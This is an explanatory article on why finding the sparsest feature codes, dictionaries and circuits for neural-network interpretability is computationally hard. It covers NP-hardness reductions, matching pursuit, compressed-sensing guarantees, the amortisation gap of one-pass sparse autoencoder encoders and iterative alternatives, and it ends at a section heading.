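# Why finding the best sparse feature set for a network is computationally hard, and how interpretability tools cope

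## Features, dictionaries and what "computationally hard" means

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this computation in terms of the network's internal variables. A large network may use millions of these variables, and researchers usually want a short explanation that accounts for what the network did using only a few of them. Finding the shortest such explanation is a search problem, and computer science has a theory of which search problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. In that theory, "hard" and "intractable" have exact meanings, though people also use these words loosely for anything with a great many possibilities.

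### Activations, features and superposition

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one position in the input. In a language model, a position is one token (a word or piece of a word), and the list may have thousands of entries. We can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron, so neurons seem like natural units of explanation. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but others respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most now look for *features* instead. A feature is a variable that the network supposedly represents and uses, such as whether the text is in French.

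The standard model gives every feature a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, then the activation is the weighted sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d .$$

Some evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The picture is still an approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. The field also has no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three definitions and used a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Anyone searching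 for the fewest features must first choose a definition.

A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than $m$ features in it if their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a very small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were rarely zero, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

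When features overlap, a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up some of its neighbours, which is called interference. Interference is usually small if few features are active at once, and smaller still in large spaces, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two features share one dimension, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero approaches perfect recovery of both features as they become rarer. With more features, a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in how many are active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a description with few active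 features, can work with a number that is linear, up to a logarithmic factor, so a network can pack its features much more tightly if they are recovered this way.

The idea that large language models use superposition is popular but uncertain. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

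### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

In the five-feature experiment the researchers chose the features themselves. For a trained language model nobody has the list, so the directions have to come from the activations. A set of candidate directions is a *dictionary*, written as a matrix $D$ with one direction per column and usually many more columns than the space has dimensions. To describe an activation with it, one looks for a list of weights $z$ such that

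$$h \approx Dz, \quad \text{with } \|z\|_0 \text{ small.}$$

The list $z$ is a *sparse code*, and $\|z\|_0$, or L0, is the number of non-zero weights in it. When there are more columns than dimensions, many codes typically give the same activation, so we use sparsity to choose among them.

The problem is older than its use on neural networks. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers studied it in the 1990s, generally with a separate search for every signal, which Barez and colleagues describe as too slow for modern language models. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the separate searches with one small trained network. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

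$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ then produces a score for one *latent* (a unit of the autoencoder), and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts that score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so only latents with positive scores stay active. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, and the decoder multiplies each column by its latent's score after ReLU, sums the results and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. The formulas do not guarantee that a latent matches a feature the network uses.

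Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant $\lambda$, pushes the code towards sparsity. It replaces L0, which counts the nonzero weights. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes that count, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can't minimize L0 directly. However, the replacement also shrinks the weights of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a step called TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. They used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

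They also noted a limit of sparsity as a goal. An infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate direction for every possible activation. A single latent would then reconstruct each activation perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the network.

### Three search problems

Three distinct problems lie behind these tools:

1. Coding: given a dictionary and one activation, find the code with the fewest non-zero weights that reconstructs the activation to a set tolerance.
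2. Dictionary learning: given many activations, find a dictionary of a set size that gives all of them sparse codes.
3. Selection: given a network and an output, find the smallest set of parts that accounts for the output.

The parts in a selection problem may be neurons, latents or larger components, and the chosen set is called a *circuit*. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research that looks for minimal sets of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. To test a candidate set, researchers typically ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with zero or an average, and check whether the network still produces the behaviour. In a trained autoencoder, the encoder produces one answer to the coding problem each time it runs, and the decoder is one answer to the dictionary problem. The autoencoder also supplies parts for the selection problem, but another method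 must choose among them.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theory measures how the time to solve a problem grows with the size $n$ of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than $n^c$ for some constant $c$, and the class P contains the problems that have such an algorithm. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, for example if it takes $n^{50}$ steps, but the distinction has proved useful.

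Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* defines NP ("nondeterministic polynomial") as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds.

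The theory usually works with yes-or-no questions. For coding, the question is whether a given activation has a code with at most $k$ non-zero weights and an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Coding is in NP because anyone given such a code can check it quickly by counting the non-zero weights, multiplying by the dictionary and measuring the error. A program that answered these questions quickly could also find the smallest number of non-zero weights that meets the error limit, by trying smaller and smaller values of $k$.

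A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is *NP-complete*. Calling a problem NP-hard is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. For example, there is no known fast algorithm for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, but nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

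### Set cover and reductions

*Set cover* is a good model for the selection of parts. The input is a list of elements, a collection of sets of those elements, and a number $k$. The question is whether $k$ of the sets together contain every element. Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets

- A = {1, 2, 3}
- B = {4, 5, 6}
- C = {1, 2, 4, 5}

A and B together cover every element, so two sets are enough. The obvious greedy method, which always takes the set with the most uncovered elements, starts with C, even though C isn't part of the best answer. That leaves 3 and 6 uncovered, and because they lie in different sets, the method has to take both A and B as well, for a total of three sets.

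A *reduction* proves a problem hard by quickly translating another problem, already known to be hard, into it. Suppose a museum wants to place $k$ guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Each corridor becomes an element, and each junction becomes the set of corridors that meet there. Then $k$ guards can watch every corridor exactly when $k$ of the sets cover every element, so a fast algorithm for set cover would also place the guards. The guard problem, known as vertex cover, is NP-hard, so set cover is too. Richard Karp included both in a 1972 list of NP-complete problems.

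One can show that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it, so that any method for solving the new problem would also solve the known one. For sparse codes or circuits, this means constructing a dictionary or a network in which a small answer exists exactly when the hard problem has a solution. Translating in the other direction, such as by rewriting the new problem as a set-cover problem, doesn't show that it is hard, because one can rewrite easy problems that way too.

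Proving that the exact minimum is NP-hard to find does not establish how close a fast algorithm can come; the hardness of approximation needs a separate proof. For set cover, the greedy method never uses more than roughly $\ln n$ times the smallest possible number of sets, where $n$ is the number of elements. For a million elements, that is a factor of about 14. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that guaranteeing a substantially better factor is NP-hard. The knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, is also NP-hard to solve exactly, but fast algorithms can get within 1% of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage.

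### Questions about every input

Suppose someone proposes a circuit and asks whether it gives the same output as the full network on every input of $n$ bits. A single input on which the two differ proves that the answer is no, and it is quick to check. In general, no comparably short proof of a yes is known, and there are $2^n$ inputs to try. Problems whose *no* answers have short proofs form the class *coNP*. Claims of minimality are hard to prove for a similar reason. One working circuit of 40 parts shows that 40 parts are enough, but showing that 39 are too few requires ruling out every 39-part circuit.

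Selection can combine the two kinds of question by asking whether there exists a set of $k$ parts that, for all inputs, reproduces the network's output. This "there exists, for all" pattern defines the class $\Sigma_2^p$ (read "sigma-two-p"), which contains both NP and coNP. Checking a proposed set is itself a coNP question, and even a program that was good at these checks might have to test exponentially many sets, one per run.

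If the requirement covers only a fixed list of a thousand prompts, the checker can run the network on each one, and the problem is back in NP. The complexity class can therefore depend on whether the explanation is local (it holds on given inputs) or global (it holds on all inputs), and the theorems about circuits depend heavily on this choice.

### Why a large search space proves nothing

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are about $10^{296}$ ways to choose 50 latents from 16 million, far more than a computer could ever list. But if the "best" 50 are the ones with the largest scores, a program can find them by reading through the scores once and keeping the 50 largest so far. This takes well under a second on an ordinary computer. The TopK step in the autoencoders of Gao and colleagues selects latents in this way, by largest score.

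The shortcut works because each score is independent of the others, so the best individuals make up the best set. In set cover, the value of one set depends on which others have already been chosen, so the shortcut fails, as it did with C. Finding the 50 latents that best *reconstruct* an activation is closer to set cover, because overlapping directions partly duplicate one another. This reconstruction problem is NP-hard in general.

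Interaction between choices doesn't by itself make a problem hard either. Suppose we want to connect 50 towns by the cheapest network of roads, given a price for each pair. There are more than $10^{81}$ possible networks, and whether a road is worth building depends on which others are built. Yet simple methods have solved this problem quickly for decades, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a new algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song that runs in time proportional to the size of the input. Anyone who calls a search over latents intractable therefore needs a reduction from a problem already known to be hard, not just a count of the combinations.

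### What a hardness result assumes

A problem can be proved NP-hard without any unproven assumptions. The usual conclusion, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the problem, follows only if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it when Quanta Magazine reviewed the question on 3 December 2026. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, put his confidence at 96% in late November.

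He had been at 97% until a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT must grow like $2^{cn}$ for some positive constant $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI announced a refutation in the same week of October. Many published lower bounds, which specify how much time a problem must take, assumed the hypothesis and are no longer justified. NP-hardness results did not use it and are unaffected.

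The refutation also shows that such theorems can have little bearing on practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes everything that could fit in a computer's memory. Basu and Sabin similarly point out that a proof of P = NP need not supply an algorithm fast enough to use.

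Hardness results also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves *every* instance of an NP-hard problem correctly, but one may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Set cover, for example, is trivial when no two sets overlap, because every non-empty set is then needed. The results also describe how running time grows with input size, so we can infer little from them about any single instance. Sudoku is NP-complete for grids of arbitrary size, but a phone solves a 9-by-9 puzzle almost instantly. One trained network with one dictionary is a single instance, and finding out whether it resembles the hard ones takes measurement or a theorem with narrower assumptions.

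## Finding the sparsest code for one activation

An autoencoder has to solve the coding problem afresh for every activation. By that point training has fixed the dictionary $D$, and the task is to describe a given activation $h$ with as few columns of $D$ as possible:

$$\min_{z}\ \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|Dz - h\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ matters because a real activation rarely equals a weighted sum of a few columns exactly. Researchers often instead allow at most $k$ non-zero weights and minimise the error. Sparse autoencoders usually also require the weights to be non-negative.

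### A proof that the problem is hard

The proof starts from a special case of set cover that is also NP-complete. There are $3m$ elements, every set contains exactly three of them, and the problem is to decide whether some $m$ of the sets cover every element. The sets in such a cover can't overlap, because $m$ sets of three can cover $3m$ elements only if they share none.

To turn it into a coding problem, we give the activation space one dimension per element. Each set becomes a column of the dictionary, with a 1 for each element in the set and 0s elsewhere. The activation $h$ is a list of $3m$ ones, and the tolerance is any number below 1.

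If a cover exists, giving each of its $m$ columns a weight of 1 reproduces $h$ exactly, because the columns don't overlap. Conversely, suppose a code has at most $m$ non-zero weights and an error below 1. If an element belonged to none of the active columns, the reconstruction would be 0 where $h$ is 1, and the error would be at least 1. So the active columns cover every element. Such a code therefore exists exactly when a cover does, and a fast algorithm for finding such codes would also decide whether a cover exists. B. K. Natarajan published a proof of this kind in 1995. The code built from a cover uses only weights of 0 and 1, so the problem stays hard when negative weights are forbidden.

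Finding a code close to the shortest is also hard. If no set has more than $B$ elements, we can add a column for every subset of every set. Removing duplicated elements from a smallest cover then leaves the same number of non-overlapping sets, so the shortest code has as many active columns as the smallest cover has sets. Luca Trevisan proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to get within a factor slightly below $\ln B$ of the smallest such cover. Since $B$ can be any constant, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a code within 10 times the shortest length, or within any other fixed factor, unless P = NP.

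Stronger assumptions give stronger limits. In 1998, Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann assumed that NP-hard problems have no *quasi-polynomial* algorithms, whose running time is $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$. They showed that, for $n$ columns and any $\gamma > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a code within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^{1-\gamma}}$ of the sparsest. This factor grows faster than any power of $\log n$. Their assumption could hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false, because an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$ can still grow much faster than any power of $\log n$. In 2015, Dean Foster, Howard Karloff and Justin Thaler reached a similar limit for algorithms that may use extra columns and leave some error, even when a perfect short code exists.

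### A greedy search that goes wrong

The usual practical method is *matching pursuit*, a greedy search. At each step, it picks the column that best aligns with the residual, the part of the activation that the code has not yet reproduced. It then subtracts that column's contribution from the residual, and it stops when the code has used the allowed number of columns.

Take an activation of six ones and three columns:

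- $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$
- $b = (0,0,0,1,1,1)$
- $c = (0,1,1,1,1,0)$

The code $a + b$ fits perfectly. With a budget of two, the greedy search misses it. It compares columns after scaling them to unit length, which gives $a$ and $b$ a score of $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and $c$ a score of $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$. So it takes $c$ with weight 1, and the squared error drops from 6 to 2. Only the first and last ones remain, and $a$ and $b$ are now equally good. Say it takes $a$. The best weights for this pair are $\tfrac34$ for $c$ and $\tfrac12$ for $a$, which reconstruct the activation as

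$$(0.5,\ 1.25,\ 1.25,\ 0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0).$$

The squared error is 1.5, of which the last dimension accounts for 1. These numbers come from *orthogonal* matching pursuit, which recomputes all the weights after each choice. Plain matching pursuit doesn't update the weight of $c$ and ends with a squared error of about 1.67.

If allowed three columns, the orthogonal version corrects its earlier mistake. It adds $b$, recomputes the weights, and finds that the best weight for $c$ is 0. A program could also solve this small problem by trying all three pairs of columns, or by solving the linear equations, since three independent columns allow only one exact answer. Neither method works for a large dictionary, which has too many sets of columns to try and too many exact solutions.

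### When the problem becomes easy

Two columns that are nearly parallel are easy to confuse. The *coherence* $\mu$ of a dictionary measures the worst case: it is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its columns. A classical result, due to David Donoho, Michael Elad, Joel Tropp and others, concerns activations with an exact code of $k$ columns. If

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

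then that code is the sparsest one, no other is as sparse, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds it in $k$ steps. In the example, the cosine between $a$ and $c$ is about 0.58, so the right-hand side is about 1.37. The guarantee covers codes with one active column, and the failed search needed two.

The same condition guarantees success for *L1 relaxation*, also known as basis pursuit. This method replaces $\|z\|_0$ with $\|z\|_1$, as the autoencoder's training loss does. The new problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

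Coherence gives a pessimistic rule, because it looks only at the worst pair. *Compressed sensing*, a theory from the mid-2000s about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, looks at larger groups of columns. Its central condition is the *restricted isometry property*. A dictionary has this property of order $s$, with constant $\delta_s$, if

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \ \le\ \|Dz\|_2^2 \ \le\ (1+\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

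for every code $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero weights. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The order that matters is $2k$, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain. Two codes with $k$ active columns each differ in at most $2k$ places, so if $\delta_{2k} < 1$ the dictionary can't send both to the same activation. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below about 0.71, L1 relaxation also finds the right code, and noise in the activation causes only a proportionate error.

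Random dictionaries satisfy the condition with high probability when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k \ln(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of columns. In the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery began to work when the constant was about 2. With that constant, a random dictionary with 16,384 columns in 2,304 dimensions (the width of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B) would allow recovery of codes with roughly 280 active columns. Any dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.019, so the coherence rule can guarantee recovery only for codes with at most 26 active columns.

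### Do learned dictionaries qualify?

These theorems would justify fast coding for interpretability if trained dictionaries met their conditions. Checking the restricted isometry property directly isn't practical, because computing its constant is NP-hard, as Andreas Tillmann and Marc Pfetsch proved in 2014. But a single pair of columns can show that a dictionary fails the condition. Suppose two unit-length columns have a cosine of 0.9. The code with weights 1 and −1 on them has a squared length of 2, but the vector it produces has a squared length of 0.2. So $\delta_2$ is at least 0.9, which rules out the L1 guarantee for the whole dictionary.

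Theorists often assume low coherence. For example, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the definition of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. The assumption is reasonable for the directions that a network itself uses, if they are spread out like random ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) calculated how much random directions overlap by averaging the cosine between each direction and its closest neighbour. The average is about 0.15 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and below 0.1 even for ten trillion directions in 6,000 dimensions.

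Even at this modest overlap of 0.15, the coherence rule covers at most three active features, but the synthetic activations in SynthSAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders, have 34 on average. The compressed-sensing count is less restrictive. With a constant of 2, recovering 34 active features takes about 420 of the 768 dimensions.

A trained dictionary may not resemble a random one, however. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) examined the decoders of small autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Many pairs of decoder columns had overlaps close to 1, though the problem shrank when training forced all columns to unit length. A dictionary learned by classical sparse coding looked almost orthogonal, but only after a softmax, which exaggerates the largest entry in each row. Sixteen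 directions in eight dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, and some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.26 in magnitude.

Those toy results can't replace a measurement on a language model's autoencoder. We might expect some high overlaps there, since a large dictionary may contain one latent for dogs and another for golden retrievers. If the dictionary failed the theorems' conditions, we would have no guarantee that a fast method finds the sparsest code. That wouldn't prove that coding is hard for that dictionary, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

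### One pass instead of a search

An autoencoder's encoder multiplies the activation by one matrix and sets the low scores to zero, without any search. Matching pursuit compares the residual with every column at every step, so it needs about 50 such multiplications to produce a code with 50 active columns.

The drawback of this saving is that each latent's score ignores what the other latents have already accounted for. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, illustrate this with wet grass, which could be caused by rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely. Because rain also explains the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof gives no direct evidence about it. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Matching pursuit does something similar when it subtracts a chosen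 column before looking for the next.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that the one-pass design must sometimes fail. Their theorem assumes $N$ features, of which at most $K \ge 2$ can be active at once. A linear map compresses them into $M < N$ dimensions. The map has the restricted isometry property and $M \ge K \log(N/K)$, so compressed sensing can recover the features. Under these conditions, an encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover every allowed code. The shortfall between its codes and the best available ones is called the *amortisation gap*. The name comes from statistics, where "amortising" means training one reusable function instead of running a separate search for each input.

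The proof works by counting dimensions:

1. Take $N$ test codes, each with a different single feature active, and write the encoder's scores before the ReLU in an $N \times N$ table, one row per code.
2. Every activation passes through only $M$ dimensions, and the scores are linear in it. The table therefore has rank at most $M$, which is less than $N$.
3. For correct recovery, each diagonal entry must equal the value of the active feature. The other entries must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
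4. Now activate features 1 and 2 together. Because the scores are linear, latent 1 receives the correct value for feature 1 plus the entry that feature 2 contributes to its column. The total must still be the value of feature 1, so the extra entry is zero.
5. The same argument applies to every pair, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. But a table with non-zero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank $N$, which contradicts step 2.

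This limitation comes from the form of the encoder, not from computing time, so it would hold even if P = NP. It also applies where compressed sensing makes the coding problem easy. It arises when features outnumber dimensions. In the greedy example, which has three columns in six dimensions, one linear map could recover every code perfectly.

The theorem also counts an encoder as failing unless it recovers every possible code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results by Rangamani, Nguyen and others showing that a one-pass encoder that starts close to the true dictionary identifies the active features of randomly drawn codes with high probability. These results are compatible with the theorem, since an encoder can fail on some codes and still succeed on most. The proof does not cover encoders with several layers or several steps.

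Vafaii and colleagues extended the limit to noisy data, where the goal is to estimate the probability that a feature is active. In their model, each feature is either on or off, independently of the others. If a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no encoder that applies a function to one fixed projection of the activation can give the right probability for every activation. This is because the correct weighting of the evidence changes with the activation, but the projection doesn't. The result covers encoders with ReLU and with JumpReLU, which zeroes scores below a learned threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on all the other scores.

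### How large is the gap?

A non-zero gap could still be too small to matter. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per activation. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered feature values, averaged over features, with 1 as a perfect score. They tested the ordinary one-pass encoder, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an encoder with at least one extra layer, and sparse coding, which optimises each code separately. They also tested *inference-time optimisation*, which keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search.

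When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP beat the one-pass encoder by about 0.1. When the true dictionary was supplied instead, the MLP was nearly 10% better and inference-time optimisation did best of all. In the realistic case, where the methods had to learn both codes and dictionary, sparse coding led by more than 10%, while inference-time optimisation on the autoencoder's own dictionary scored about the same as the ordinary encoder. In a larger test with known codes, 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap between the MLP and the one-pass encoder was slightly wider.

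They then trained three kinds of encoder on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Each had a dictionary of 16,896 columns in 768 dimensions, and training used 406 million tokens. The iterative method was a locally competitive algorithm, in which active latents suppress overlapping ones over 100 steps.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average active latents | Median interpretability score |
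|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (ReLU) | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The interpretability score measures how well GPT-4o could predict where a latent fires from a written explanation of it, over 500 latents per method. The MLP was better than the one-pass encoder on all three measures, although 22% of its latents never fired, compared with 11% for the other. The iterative method used far fewer latents but reconstructed worse, so the table doesn't show whether it or the MLP is nearer the optimum. None of the iterative method's weights were exactly zero, so its count excludes those below $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues also had not tuned the method for this scale. No one knows the true codes for GPT-2, so these figures compare the encoders but don't measure the full gap.

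Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had already tried inference-time optimisation on language models in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The paper introduced a gated encoder, which computes separately which latents are active and how strongly. In an appendix, they froze the dictionaries of gated and ordinary autoencoders and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a relative of orthogonal matching pursuit that takes less computation. They then measured how well the language model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced its activation. Gradient pursuit did better than both types of encoder, but its advantage over the gated one was much smaller, so better one-pass encoders can close part of the gap.

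Surprisingly, when the search could use only 10 latents, it described activations better with a dictionary from an autoencoder that normally used about 100 than with one from an autoencoder trained to use 10. Rajamanoharan and colleagues considered an exact solution infeasible for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of columns, and they treated the search as a practical upper bound on what any encoder could achieve with these dictionaries. The bound is rough because gradient pursuit is also greedy and can make the same kind of mistake as the search that started with $c$.

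More recent work suggests that the encoder may not be the main problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an iterative method for the L1 relaxation that alternates between reducing the error and shrinking the weights, setting small ones to zero. They generated synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 features and tested whether they could tell from the codes if one particular feature was strong, using combinations of features that never occurred in training. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes led to the right answer about 97% of the time for every number of features. With a dictionary from a trained autoencoder, FISTA recovered the features no better than the autoencoder's own encoder did, because the learned columns pointed in the wrong directions and a better search over codes could not correct them.

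### Encoders that search in several steps

If one pass is the limitation, the obvious remedy is to build a search into the autoencoder and train the dictionary to go with it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) did this with matching pursuit. Their autoencoder, MP-SAE, has no encoder matrix. At step $t$ it picks the dictionary column $d$ that best aligns with the residual $r_t$ and subtracts that column's share:

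$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d^\top r_t)\, d .$$

*From Flat to Hierarchical* restates two classical guarantees for this procedure. Each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the column just chosen, and each step reduces the error. Neither guarantee implies that the code is the sparsest or that its columns are the right ones. The error also fell at every step in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on synthetic activations whose features they knew. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best but did poorly at recovering the features. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, the other autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well. MP-SAE reconstructed them better, but its recovery of the features got worse. They attribute this to overfitting, because more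 overlap creates more combinations of columns that match an activation by accident, and a flexible search finds them.

On the same benchmark, the best autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting whether features were present (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic probes with the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features, and these reached 0.97. A logistic probe is also a one-pass detector, with one projection and one threshold. So on this data a single pass can detect common features very well if it has the right weights, and most of the autoencoders' shortfall must come from how they learn. However, the probes only had to detect whether a feature was present, which is easier than the exact recovery that the amortisation theorem requires.

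Searching in several steps doesn't always lead to overfitting. Vafaii and colleagues built an autoencoder, BeFOND, that starts with an estimate of whether each latent is on and revises all the estimates together. Active latents lower the scores of latents that overlap with them. On data from the same benchmark, BeFOND recovered the feature directions more accurately than the one-pass autoencoders. Removing this interaction between latents made recovery less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew with the overlap.

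They also trained it on activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents and 10 steps per code. When classifying text from a single latent, it was right 78.9% of the time, against 77.4% for the best one-pass method trained on the same 50 million tokens. With five latents per classification, the differences were smaller. The margin was wider, 0.827 to 0.748, in a test of whether changing latents alters one attribute of a concept without affecting the others.

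The search alone doesn't explain BeFOND's results, because BeFOND also updates its dictionary by an unusual rule that speeds up the learning of rare features. Another iterative method in the comparison, which used a standard dictionary rule, scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-pass methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who paired FISTA with classical dictionary learning on the same layer of Gemma, also found a modest benefit. Classifiers that used their codes averaged 95.8% over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations.

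### Can the network read the code?

Interpretability researchers want the features that the network uses, which the next layer has to read from the activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report an argument, which goes back to work at Anthropic in 2023, that a network could hardly use a feature that only an iterative optimisation algorithm can recover. A weak encoder may therefore also be a good filter, because it can find only what a simple readout can find. If so, part of the amortisation gap consists of structure that the network never uses, and closing the gap would make the explanation worse.

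O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive. The activations they study result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, and later layers can process them further, so a network may not need to read everything in one step. Their MLP encoder's higher interpretability scores are also evidence against the concern that stronger encoders produce meaningless latents. But a latent can be easy to describe even if it plays no part in the network's computation, and the scores don't measure whether it does.

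*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the disagreement more precise by separating the claim that a network represents features as directions from the claim that the next layer can read them with a linear map. People often merge the two, but the second requires more dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. If we ignore the unknown constants in both formulas, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096, which by the same rough calculation would allow linear recovery with only about 38 of the million features active at once.

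A network of that size with 100 active features would therefore have to tolerate errors or spread the reading over several steps, and a one-pass encoder would then miss features that the network uses. If its features are sparser, a linear readout is enough, and the objection to stronger encoders is more convincing. Even then, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily access, under reasonable levels of sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called it important to know whether the network uses the features that a one-pass encoder misses, but left the question open. Measuring reconstruction error can't settle it, because an activation may contain a pattern that nothing downstream responds to.

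### Several equally sparse codes

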